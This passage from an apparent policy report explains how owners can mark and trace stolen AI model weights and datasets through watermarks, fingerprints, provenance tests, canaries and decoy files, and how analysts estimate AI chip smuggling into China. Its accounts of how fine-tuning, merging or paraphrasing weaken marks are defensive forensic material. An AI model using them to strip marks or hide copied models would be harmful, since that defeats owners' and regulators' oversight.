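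People who accept that distillation happened still disagree about its importance. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting and limiting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

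### What happens when someone uses the copy

A thief needs AI chips to run stolen weights, but perhaps not many. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold a one-terabyte model. They would draw roughly as much power as a few homes with the heating on, which is far too little for power use to reveal them. A thief would need a conspicuous site only to serve millions of users.

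The owner also can't see how people use a stolen copy. When people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, Anthropic could ban and report their accounts because the model runs on systems Anthropic oversees, according to CBS News. Someone running a stolen copy on their own hardware has no account to ban. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so cost alone would not prevent misuse.

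None of this evidence is relevant to weights that a developer has released for anyone to download, because nobody holds them without authorisation, although the licence may still restrict some uses. The models that NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot distilled include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released openly. Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers, in which case OpenAI would have had no log of the requests and no theft to detect.

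## Can copied weights and data be marked?

An owner who can't watch what happens to a stolen copy can try to mark it so that it can be recognised later. The mark has to survive changes to the model. Whoever holds the copy might train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), store its weights with fewer digits (quantisation), delete the weights that matter least (pruning), or blend its weights with another model's (merging). People do all of these for ordinary reasons, so a mark can fade without anyone trying to remove it.

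A white-box test requires the file of weights, while a black-box test requires only sending the suspect model questions and reading its answers. If a rival offers its model only as an online service, the owner can run only black-box tests unless a court makes the rival hand over the file.

### Watermarks in the weights

A weight watermark is a pattern hidden in a model's numbers, comparable to the coded chips that Swiss factories mixed into dynamite. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent design. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its internal state. The researchers look for combinations of these numbers that the model relies on and that compression hardly changes. They then choose secret texts and a secret key, and train the model a little more until its internal state follows a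 pattern set by the key whenever it processes those texts.

To check a suspect file, the owner runs the secret texts through it and scores how closely the internal state follows the key. If the scores of unmarked models follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate at a threshold T is

FPR = ½ erfc(T ÷ (σ√2))

where erfc is a standard function for the tails of a bell curve. A threshold of 3σ gives about 0.13%. It is the same calculation as for a nuclear plant's stock balance, where 1.645σ gives 5%.

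Ding and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The marked versions scored between 3.75 and 6.09, and the unmarked versions between −0.22 and 1.37. Because an unmarked version scored as high as 1.37, the scores of unmarked models may not centre on zero, in which case the formula would underestimate false alarms.

Pruning and quantisation left every model with at least 82% of its watermark score. After fine-tuning, four of the models kept at least 68%, but the fifth, a DeepSeek model, kept only 18%. Its score of 0.66 was lower than one unmarked model's 1.37. The watermark had also damaged the DeepSeek model most, lowering its result on a test of common sense by seven percentage points. Ding and colleagues do not guarantee that the watermark will survive if a thief trains a new model on the original's answers, because the new model's internal state need not resemble the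 original's.

*SEAL* (2025) reports that another weight watermark survived removal attempts better. After attempts that included fine-tuning, merging and distillation, testers who had the weights found errors in an average of 0.95% of the mark's bits.

An owner who licenses a model to several companies can mark each copy differently to show which one leaked. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes a way to do this for models that contain many sub-networks and send each piece of text to only a few of them. If the owner has the leaked model's file, they read the mark from which sub-networks handle certain secret prompts. If they can only query the model online, they use the probabilities it gives to each word to find the most likely mark, then check that this mark explains the answers better than an unmarked model would.

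### Secret questions

An owner can also train a model to give particular answers to secret prompts, which researchers call a fingerprint. Suppose there are 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model would give the marked answer to each by chance one time in ten. It would match two on average. The chance that it matches at least 10 is

P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k), for k from 10 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 20. The sum is about 0.000007, or 1 in 140,000. A real copy that still gave 70% of the marked answers would reach 10 matches 98% of the time. If fine-tuning had left it with only 40%, it would reach 10 just 24% of the time.

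The 1 in 140,000 figure is based on an unrelated model giving each marked answer 10% of the time. If the answers are natural enough that it gives each one 30% of the time, the chance of 10 matches rises to almost 5%. Testing more models also raises the risk of a false accusation. At the 1 in 140,000 rate, an owner who tested 100,000 unrelated models would have about a 50% chance of accusing at least one of them.

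An owner could also cheat by choosing the "secret" answers after seeing the suspect model's outputs. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Bits to Beliefs* that owners avoid suspicion of this by registering their key with a trusted timestamping service before releasing the model.

Their own fingerprint uses 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers. A secret key determines which answer counts as 0 and which as 1. The researchers edit one layer of the model so that it switches its answer to about half of the questions, and the 192 answers then encode a 64-bit identity. The encoding is redundant enough that the owner can recover the identity even if 8 of the 24 bytes of answers are wrong. An unmarked copy of the same model would get nearly every byte wrong because it would still give the original answers.

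Hong and colleagues recovered the identity from all three models they tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and merging. Five older fingerprints did much worse, and none had a success rate above about 4% after the researchers merged a marked Qwen model with another model.

The winning method's developers ran the comparison. One of the five older fingerprints, *iSeal* (2025), could reach 100% in its own developers' tests, but it scored 10% on one of Hong and colleagues' models before anyone had modified the model. Fingerprints seem to do best when their designers test them, so a court would want results from someone with no method to promote.

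### Testing whether one model derives from another

Some tests need no planted mark. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to the suspect model, the supposed parent and several unrelated control models, and count how often the suspect's next word matches each other model's. A statistical test, corrected for the number of comparisons, then shows whether the suspect matches the parent more often than it matches each control.

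For example, suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. The difference is about 4.7 standard errors, too large to be chance. With 100 prompts, the same difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

Nikolić and colleagues collected more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their test identified 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of its positive results were correct. Using more prompts would not remove all the errors, because two medical models trained independently on similar data may give similar answers.

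*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether models share a common origin by using multiple-choice questions that the parent model gets wrong. From 3,000 candidates, it selects 40 where the parent confidently gives the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model rarely chooses that answer. A shared mistake is better evidence of common descent than a shared correct answer, which any good model might give.

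In a trial on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Four older tests detected between 7% and 19% at the same false-positive rate. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reported that one of those four detected about 95% of derived models with no false positives.

The gap arose partly because the older tests often prepared their questions in one format and put them to suspect models in another. When the researchers used the same plain format throughout, the best older test detected 82% and Stemma detected 90%.

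As in the warehouse example, false alarms add up in a wide search. If an owner tested 10,000 models and 100 of them were derived from its own, Stemma's rates would give about 88 correct accusations and 99 false ones.

### Evidence from the order of training

Some derivation tests have a false-positive rate that the owner can calculate exactly. Developers usually feed training texts to a model in random order, and the model memorizes later texts slightly better. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the owner's training data, and check whether it rises with the text's position in the training run.

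A model trained independently can't correlate systematically with the owner's random shuffle. A model derived from the owner's has only a tiny correlation with it, but testing on many texts makes that correlation detectable. With 100,000 texts, a correlation of 0.02 would arise by chance less than once in a billion tries.

The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models. In all but six, a correlation as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most once in 100 million tries. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting text than their parent models, which suggests that changing a model enough to avoid detection can also damage it. The test also suggested that the documentation of a popular research model misstated which dataset its developers had used.

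The test needed queries totaling 100,000 tokens for one model family and 5 million for the other. If the owner can't query the suspect model and has only text that someone produced with it, the simpler version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another version needs only a few hundred, but the owner has to retrain several copies of the model. In every case, the owner must have kept a record of the training order, and some developers may not want to show a court their training data.

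### Planted records in datasets

The owner of a dataset has a harder problem, because a model can reproduce details of a text without having trained on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) describe a model whose developers removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to an invented alternative, because reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan pages mention it. To calculate the false-positive rate of a test for training on the disputed data, the owner would need to know how the same model would behave without that data, and outsiders can't retrain it.

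A planted record, or canary, avoids this problem if the owner chooses it at random. The steps are:

1. The owner draws one code at random from a set of, say, 1,000 and hides it in the dataset, for instance in a part of a web page that readers don't see.
2. After a suspect model appears, the owner measures how likely the model finds each of the 1,000 codes.
3. The owner ranks them and checks the position of the published code.

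If the model never saw the code, the code is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top k of N codes is at most k ÷ N, or 1% for the top 10 of 1,000. This holds only if nobody repeats the code elsewhere, so it should mean nothing to anyone but the owner. Zhang and colleagues also count it as evidence if the model reproduces a long passage word for word, provided that the prompt didn't contain the passage.

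According to *Winter Soldier* (2025), earlier tests of dataset ownership all depended on knowing how likely the model finds a text, which many online services don't reveal. *Winter Soldier* instead used planted data to teach a model a secret response it had never seen in training. The dataset's owner can check for this response using only the model's top few predictions.

Paraphrasing makes canaries harder to detect. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes 36,000 trials of canaries that steer a model towards particular topics. A model trained on fully paraphrased text still scored higher than one that wasn't in more than 86% of comparisons. The developers consider the method suitable for court. That may be right for a strong match, but at this level of accuracy a strict threshold would miss many models that had trained on the text.

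### Marks in a model's answers

Planted records protect data that the owner publishes. A developer can protect a model's answers in a similar way with a text watermark, which could help prove distillation. The watermark uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into a "green" list and the rest, and makes the model choose green words slightly more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green words.

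Researchers call such a watermark "radioactive" if a model trained on the marked text picks up the same preference for green words. Suppose half of all words are green by chance, and the developer collects 10,000 words from a suspect model. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so 52% green would be four standard errors above the expected 50%, which happens by chance about once in 30,000 tries.

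*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that a model trained on watermarked text picked up a detectable preference for the watermark's patterns even when only 5% of its training text was marked. Chance alone would produce such a result less than 1 time in 100,000. For images, *BitMark* (2025) reports 99.7% detection at a 1% false-positive rate when the model trained on marked images had the same architecture as the model that generated them.

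*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) describes marking answers by choosing words that a student model is especially likely to learn from. This gave stronger detection with less damage to the answers, even when the student's architecture was unknown. Marking doesn't seem to make answers less useful for training. In tests reported in *TextSeal* (2026), small models improved about as much on school mathematics after learning from marked answers as from unmarked ones.

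Dataset owners can use the same approach. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), the owner publishes only a watermarked rewrite of the dataset and later queries suspect models to see whether they prefer the watermark's green words. But according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), a model that never trained on the data may also prefer green words when tested on the marked text, if it writes like the model that produced that text. The owner should therefore also test models that can't have seen the data, to set a baseline.

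A thief with the weights can leave out the software that adds the watermark, so some developers have tried to train the watermark into the weights. In the tests in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), most such marks survived pruning and quantisation but were not durable overall. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a method that recovers part of what merging destroys. Fine-tuning can also weaken a mark unevenly. According to *OpenStamp* (2026), a mark may remain strong in general text but fade in answers to instructions, the kind of text most chatbot users would generate.

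### Decoy files

Except for decoy files, these marks only help identify a copy that somebody has already found. If a thief runs a stolen model in private, nobody else can query it or inspect the file, so even a perfect watermark cannot be checked. Decoy files can raise an alert when the thief opens or uses them.

A decoy, or honeytoken, is a file or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. The owner gives it a tempting name, puts it among real files and sets software to report any access. *Koney* (2025), for example, includes a fake access key and a document called "passwords". Almost any access to a decoy deserves investigation, unlike most other entries in an access log.

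Some decoys can also work after the thief has left the network. A thief can use a stolen decoy password only by trying it on the owner's system, and the attempt reveals the theft even if nobody noticed the break-in (*PHANTOM*, 2026). A document can contain a beacon that contacts the owner when someone opens it, but the beacon may not work if the computer is offline. Model weights are only numbers and don't contact anyone, so a fake weights file could raise an alarm while a thief was copying it, but not afterwards.

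Decoys work in datasets too. *Deception-in-Depth Using Multiple Layers of Deception* (2024) describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn extra commission by improperly passing loan requests to an outside lender. Fake requests made up 20% of the list, and they exposed all the misuse. Someone who misuses records picked at random from such a list has an 80% chance of avoiding the fakes with one record, but only an 11% chance with ten.

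An owner who shares data with several organisations can give each one different decoys, so that a misused decoy shows whose copy it came from. *AnonTokens* (2019) notes that two recipients can find the decoys by comparing their copies, because only the real records appear in both. A thief may also recognise a decoy that looks generic, and an insider who knows which files are real can take only those.

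### What would a match prove in court?

| Evidence | What the tester needs | What a match supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight watermark | The file | The file descends from a marked copy | Whether the holder obtained it lawfully |
| Secret questions | Queries | The model derives from the marked one | Whether the owner chose the key in advance |
| Similar answers, no mark | Queries | The models are unusually alike | Whether similar training explains it |
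| Training order | Queries and the owner's training records | The model derives from that training run | Whether the holder obtained it lawfully |
| Random planted record | Usually word probabilities | The developer trained on text containing the record | Where the developer got the text |
| Mark in answers | Queries or the file | The developer trained on marked answers | Who collected the answers |
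| Decoy | Alerts on the owner's systems | Someone opened or used the decoy | Who did it, and what else they took |

A match shows where a model or dataset came from, but a court would still have to decide whether anyone diverted it. A company that built its model from openly released weights may have complied with the licence. A developer may have picked up marked answers from web pages where customers had posted them, so the owner would also need account records to show that the developer collected them directly.

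The tests differ most in how well they can support a claimed error rate. For a random canary or a training order, the error rate follows from a random choice the owner made, and an expert can check the calculation. For a test that looks for similar answers, the error rate depends on which unrelated models the researchers used for comparison. Stemma's developers warn against using its scores as the sole basis for enforcement, and recommend considering them alongside licences and development records.

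A neutral tester would also make the evidence more convincing. In *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), the accuser gives the dataset to a trusted arbiter, who queries the suspect model. The accused company then can't object that the accuser picked only the answers that matched. But the company would know about the test, and could change how its model responded before the arbiter began.

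## How much diversion goes undetected?

A serial number, an impurity profile or a watermark can help investigators only if a diversion has left them something to examine. To estimate how many diversions nobody ever notices, analysts usually start from the known cases:

total diversion = known diversion ÷ detection rate

Suppose police know of 40 stolen drums. If the detection rate is 80%, thieves took 50 drums, but if it is 1%, they took 4,000. The 40 known drums would look the same either way, so analysts can't work out the detection rate from even a long list of known cases. They have to find it some other way or assume it.

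### Random and targeted checks

Suppose officials visit 100 foreign buyers and find that 10 have diverted their goods. If the officials picked the buyers at random, about 10% of all buyers are probably diverting goods. If they picked buyers who looked suspicious, the overall rate might be only 1% if they are good at spotting diverters, or 10% if their choices are no better than random.

The U.S. Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that the Bureau of Industry and Security couldn't measure how much its end-use checks on trade linked to Russia and Belarus improved compliance.

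Random checks can put an upper limit on how common diversion is, even when they find none. If 1% of items have gone missing, the chance that 300 random checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An inspector who finds nothing wrong in 300 random checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the diverted share is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of checks.

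The number of chips that need checking hardly depends on the size of the stock. If they were chosen at random, 300 chips out of a million would be enough, although that is only 0.03%. The auditors complained that officers check less than 1% of the items exported each year, but a low percentage doesn't by itself mean that they check too few.

In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed random inspections of exported AI chips. They calculated the number of inspections as

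n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

where S is the number of controlled chips abroad, N is the smallest number of smuggled chips worth detecting, and p is the required confidence. For a million chips, 10,000 of them smuggled, and 90% confidence, n is 229. Raising the confidence to 95% brings it to 298. With 10 million chips abroad, 10,000 would be only 0.1% of the stock, and an inspector would need about 2,300 checks for the same 90% confidence.

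The researchers put the cost at about $11 million a year, mostly for staff. BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, so it could have made 300 of them random without hiring more inspectors. It would still have needed a registry of chips to draw the sample from, and chips missing from the registry could never be selected.

Inspectors may also fail to recognise a diversion, as with the dummies at nuclear sites. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees showed American inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Prosecutors have also accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. If inspectors recognised only half of the diversions they checked, 300 checks that found no diversion would show only that the true share diverted was below about 2%.

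A chip can also be diverted after it passes inspection. In one 2024 case, described in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre for about 2,400 H100 chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips went to China. Inspectors would have to keep checking new samples of chips at unpredictable times to catch a scheme like this.

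If 300 random checks found three diverted chips, the best estimate of the diversion rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. In a stock of a million chips, that would mean about 10,000 diverted chips, with a range of roughly 2,000 to 29,000. If officials already knew of 2,500 of them, the detection rate would be 25% on the central estimate, but could be as low as 9%. Existing estimates of chip smuggling are not based on random samples, so they rely on an assumed detection rate.

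### From 282,000 alleged to 530,000 estimated

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed of these estimates. It covers chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025, but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

It starts with a list of 12 alleged cases totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro's servers account for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed's for about 111,000, together 89% of the total.

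The figure of 50,000 Megaspeed chips on Epoch AI's list comes from a material balance. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. As with plutonium at Tokai-mura, the gap doesn't show that any material is actually gone, or where it went. Outsiders also can't repeat Nvidia's count.

The Supermicro figure is based on $2.5 billion of servers that prosecutors say a front company bought. The specific shipments to China that they describe total only about $510 million, and Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the two amounts. But prosecutors also allege in the indictment that most of the servers went to China, so $510 million probably understates the value of the diverted servers.

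Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power has come to light, with a median of 25%. Dividing 282,000 by 0.25 gives about 1.1 million. Yet the median of the model's estimate from diversion cases is only about 530,000, because Epoch AI reduces the allegations before it divides:

- It counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers. The midpoint is about 106,000 H100-equivalents.
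- It counts between zero and 50,000 of the Megaspeed chips. The midpoint is about 56,000 H100-equivalents.
- It then multiplies by a general allowance for false or exaggerated reports, with a median of 80%.

With some 30,000 from the other ten cases, these midpoints add up to about 192,000, which the allowance reduces to 153,000. Dividing by 0.25 gives roughly 610,000. Discounts on the smaller cases and the way the model combines skewed ranges probably explain the rest of the difference from the model's 530,000. The same division would give 530,000 if about 130,000 H100-equivalents were known to have reached China.

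Reasonable people could disagree about the known total as well as the detection rate. The smallest total in the table counts only the $510 million of Supermicro servers and leaves out Megaspeed.

| Known diversion (H100-equivalents) | Total if 10% is detected | Total if 25% is detected | Total if 80% is detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 600,000 | 240,000 | 75,000 |
| 130,000 | 1.3 million | 520,000 | 160,000 |
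| 282,000 | 2.8 million | 1.1 million | 350,000 |

Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate. Its main text has 10% to 80%, while a note has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The difference hardly affects the central estimate of the smuggled total, but it changes the low estimate. If the known total is 130,000, a detection rate of 80% means that smugglers moved about 160,000, and a rate of 60% means about 220,000.

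The median matters more, and Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for other crimes, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these crimes closer to chip smuggling than drug trafficking is, because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. It also argues that detection should be easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments.

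The argument about repeat offenders is good, but the analogy with tax is weaker. A tax office can compare a taxpayer's return with a report from the employer in many cases. No one files a similar return for a server in Malaysia, which suggests a detection rate below 25%. But a few companies make nearly all the chips, and a scheme as large as the alleged Supermicro one is hard to keep out of everyone's records, which suggests a higher rate. There is no strong reason to prefer 25% to 15% or 40%.

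The detection rate also rises with time, because some cases take years to surface. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China in 2023 and 2024. The case is not on Epoch AI's list from April. The estimated undetected share for 2025 will therefore be different in 2028, even if Epoch AI was right about how much was smuggled.

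### An estimate from the resale market

Epoch AI also estimated smuggling by multiplying the number of sellers in China by how much each sells. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, so sellers advertise.

The inputs for 2024 come from CNAS's 2025 paper, which starts from reports of about 70 online sellers and assumes that the true number was between 38 and 150. It also assumes that each sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric mean of each range's endpoints is about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which makes roughly 118,000 chips a year.

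CNAS's estimate depends mostly on the upper end of its range for sales per seller. Its tally of news reports gave an average of only about 200 chips a year per seller, and 75 sellers at that rate would sell 15,000. The researchers chose a much higher range because journalists had also reported single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. A few sellers of that size would sell more chips than all the others combined, but nobody knows how many there are.

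For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to 20–200 sellers because fewer journalists were counting them. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had banned the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times had reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in those months. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers reporters could find, and raised its estimate by about a fifth to include the rest.

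The median estimate from the resale market is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval from the diversion cases is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined the two estimates by running thousands of simulations, each averaging one value drawn from each estimate, with more weight on the diversion cases. The combined median is 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

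The average favours 530,000 over 700,000 but comes out close to 700,000 because both ranges have a long tail of very large values, and averaging spreads the effect of those values over more of the runs. Averaging also narrows the interval, because a very low draw from one range seldom coincides with a very low draw from the other.

The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resale evidence, because the same news stories described how a broker obtained chips and how he sold them. Epoch AI also notes that the servers the Financial Times saw on sale may have come partly from the alleged Supermicro scheme. If reporters exaggerated, both estimates would be too high, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

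### Do the three estimates confirm one another?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts smuggling in 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk is a newsletter about China and technology.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | About 140,000 chips | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
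| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

*Figures are in H100-equivalents except for CNAS's. Medians don't add up exactly.*

The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model for that year uses CNAS's ranges for sellers and sales. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations, and the two that cover 2025 also rely on the Supermicro indictment. Researchers behind the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates also commented on Epoch AI's draft. The overlap therefore shows that people who start from the same reports arrive at similar totals, but it is very little evidence that those reports are representative.

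The estimates also change a lot when a new case appears. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges. In 2023, CNAS researchers gave a median estimate of 12,500 smuggled chips for 2024, and by 2025 their median for the same year was 11 times higher.

ChinaTalk also treated CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, although about a third of the chips in CNAS's model were older A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

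ChinaTalk had one independent check on its chip count. A colleague who hadn't seen the count estimated China's total computing power from what its AI models need, and both estimates came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But smuggled chips are only about 16% of that total. Without them it would be about 2.35 million, still well inside ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the check can't be used to distinguish a lot of smuggling from none.

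Readers can mistake a repeated estimate for new evidence. Epoch AI added its smuggling figures to its public data on chip ownership the day after it published them, so later studies that use the data can't confirm the figures. Tavenner cites "one estimate" of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, which could be either ChinaTalk's total or Epoch AI's count of chips. Grunewald, one of the researchers behind the CNAS estimate, wrote in November that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). ChinaTalk's figures imply a share of about 53%.

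SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has a newer and higher estimate. It thinks more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, which appeared after Jensen Huang's sudden departure from Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also says the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion.

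The firm didn't publish the number of chips, so its figure is hard to compare with the others. Tom's Hardware calculates that 1.5 gigawatts could mean 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million of the newer B200s. A B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so the two cases differ by 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, which use about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the total is only 1.5 million H100-equivalents, just inside Epoch AI's range.

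### Seizure rates

Drug agencies have an advantage over anyone who counts smuggled chips, because they can estimate the total without using the known cases. They can survey the crops or the users. The usual measure is

seizure rate = amount seized ÷ (amount seized + amount that reached users)

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that the world produced about 3,700 tons of pure cocaine in 2023, while governments seized about 2,275 tons. Dividing seizures by production gives a seizure rate of 61%, which is far too high because the seized weight includes cutting agents. If the seized powder averaged 60% purity, the rate would be about 37%.

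The same method works for acetic anhydride. If heroin makers used the 12,000 to 67,000 litres needed to process Afghanistan's 2023 opium harvest, the 23,695 litres that governments seized that year were 26% to 66% of the supply headed to them. The range is wide because estimates of the heroin yield vary so much. The calculation also compares worldwide seizures with one country's harvest, and stocks of older opium may have supplied some of that year's heroin.

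A seizure rate counts intercepted shipments, so it leaves out chemicals that police learn about only after someone has used them to make heroin. This is why Epoch AI assumed a higher detection rate for chips than the seizure rates for some drugs.

### Mirrored trade statistics

Subtracting one government's trade figures from another's, as the OPCW can do with chemicals, can also give an estimate:

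gap = imports that the buyer's country records − exports that the seller's country records

Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price on the Kezhan customs form, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 12,000 servers, or about 97,000 chips if each server holds eight.

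The method works here because the smuggler and the buyer have different incentives. The smuggler wants to hide the shipment from officials in Malaysia, but the buyer in China has broken no Chinese law and can declare the servers accurately. Kezhan's "storage chassis" carried the product code for computing servers, so it may well be included in the Chinese figure.

As with chemicals, much of the gap could be innocent. For example, a Malaysian server sold to China through Singapore might be counted on only one side of the comparison. The Chinese figure may also include servers that exporters could lawfully sell to China. But the gap could also understate diversion, because it leaves out chips that went through other countries or entered under a false customs code.

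Juniewicz also produced the Epoch AI estimate, but the trade figures come from two governments, so they corroborate it much better than another model built on the same news reports would. The $13.4 million of openly declared chips that C4ADS found is less than half a percent of the gap, so either smugglers rarely declare the chips openly or much of the gap has nothing to do with smuggled chips.

### Comparing two lists

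Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one list has n₁ cases, another has n₂, and m cases are on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose customs officers know of 60 smuggling schemes, informants know of 40, and 12 schemes are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200 schemes. Together the lists contain 88 different schemes, so an estimated 112 are unknown.

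This method, capture-recapture, assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose there are really 400 schemes. Independent lists would share about six. But if customs officers often tell informants' handlers what they know, the overlap might be 12, and the formula would give 200. If cases on one list are less likely to be on the other, the estimate will be too high.

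Epoch AI's tables of diversion and resale cases overlap because the same reporting covered both ends of the trade, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many cases went undetected. The diversion table has 12 cases. The resale table has five of the same cases and one other named seller, Gate of the Era. The capture-recapture formula would give 12 × 6 ÷ 5, or about 14 cases in all, which would imply that journalists and prosecutors had missed only one or two.

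GAO's inquiry into explosives stores was in effect a small capture-recapture study. ATF's database contained four of the five incidents that GAO's auditors found. This suggests a reporting rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to more than 99%. An agency willing to tell an auditor about a loss is probably also more likely to have reported it to ATF, so 80% may be too high.

With more lists, statisticians can allow for some of the dependence between them. In 2014 Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser at the British Home Office, used this approach to estimate the number of modern slavery victims in the United Kingdom. Police, charities and other bodies had identified 2,744 possible victims in 2013, and he estimated from the overlaps between their lists that there were 10,000 to 13,000 in total. That would make the detection rate 21% to 27%. Other researchers have since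 questioned whether the lists could support such an estimate.

Modelling cannot account for a case that has no chance of appearing on any list, such as a cash purchase made with consistent false papers.

### Covert purchases

Officials can also measure a detection probability by posing as criminals. They try to buy a controlled input under a false identity and count how many sellers refuse or report them.

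GAO has run covert tests several times. In a test it reported in 2016, its investigators set up three sham companies and applied for licences to hold radioactive material. They got one licence and used it to obtain commitments from sellers for a dangerous quantity, though no material was shipped. The test proved that a sham company could get a licence, but it gave a very weak estimate of how often, since one success in three tries is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between 1% and 91%. Ten successes in 30 tries would narrow that range to between 17% and 53%.

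Investigators can estimate how often sellers report smugglers by placing test orders. Suppose they place 30 orders for AI servers through new shell companies, and sellers report six of them, or 20%. If officials receive 50 reports of genuine smugglers in the same year, the estimated number of attempts is 50 ÷ 0.2, or 250.

The calculation holds only if investigators picked the sellers at random and behaved like real smugglers. Experienced smugglers know which sellers ask few questions, so the real reporting rate may be lower than 20% and the real number of attempts higher. Test buyers would also have to be convincing, though their cover would be cheap. According to CNAS, anyone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars.

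### What could anyone estimate for weights and data?

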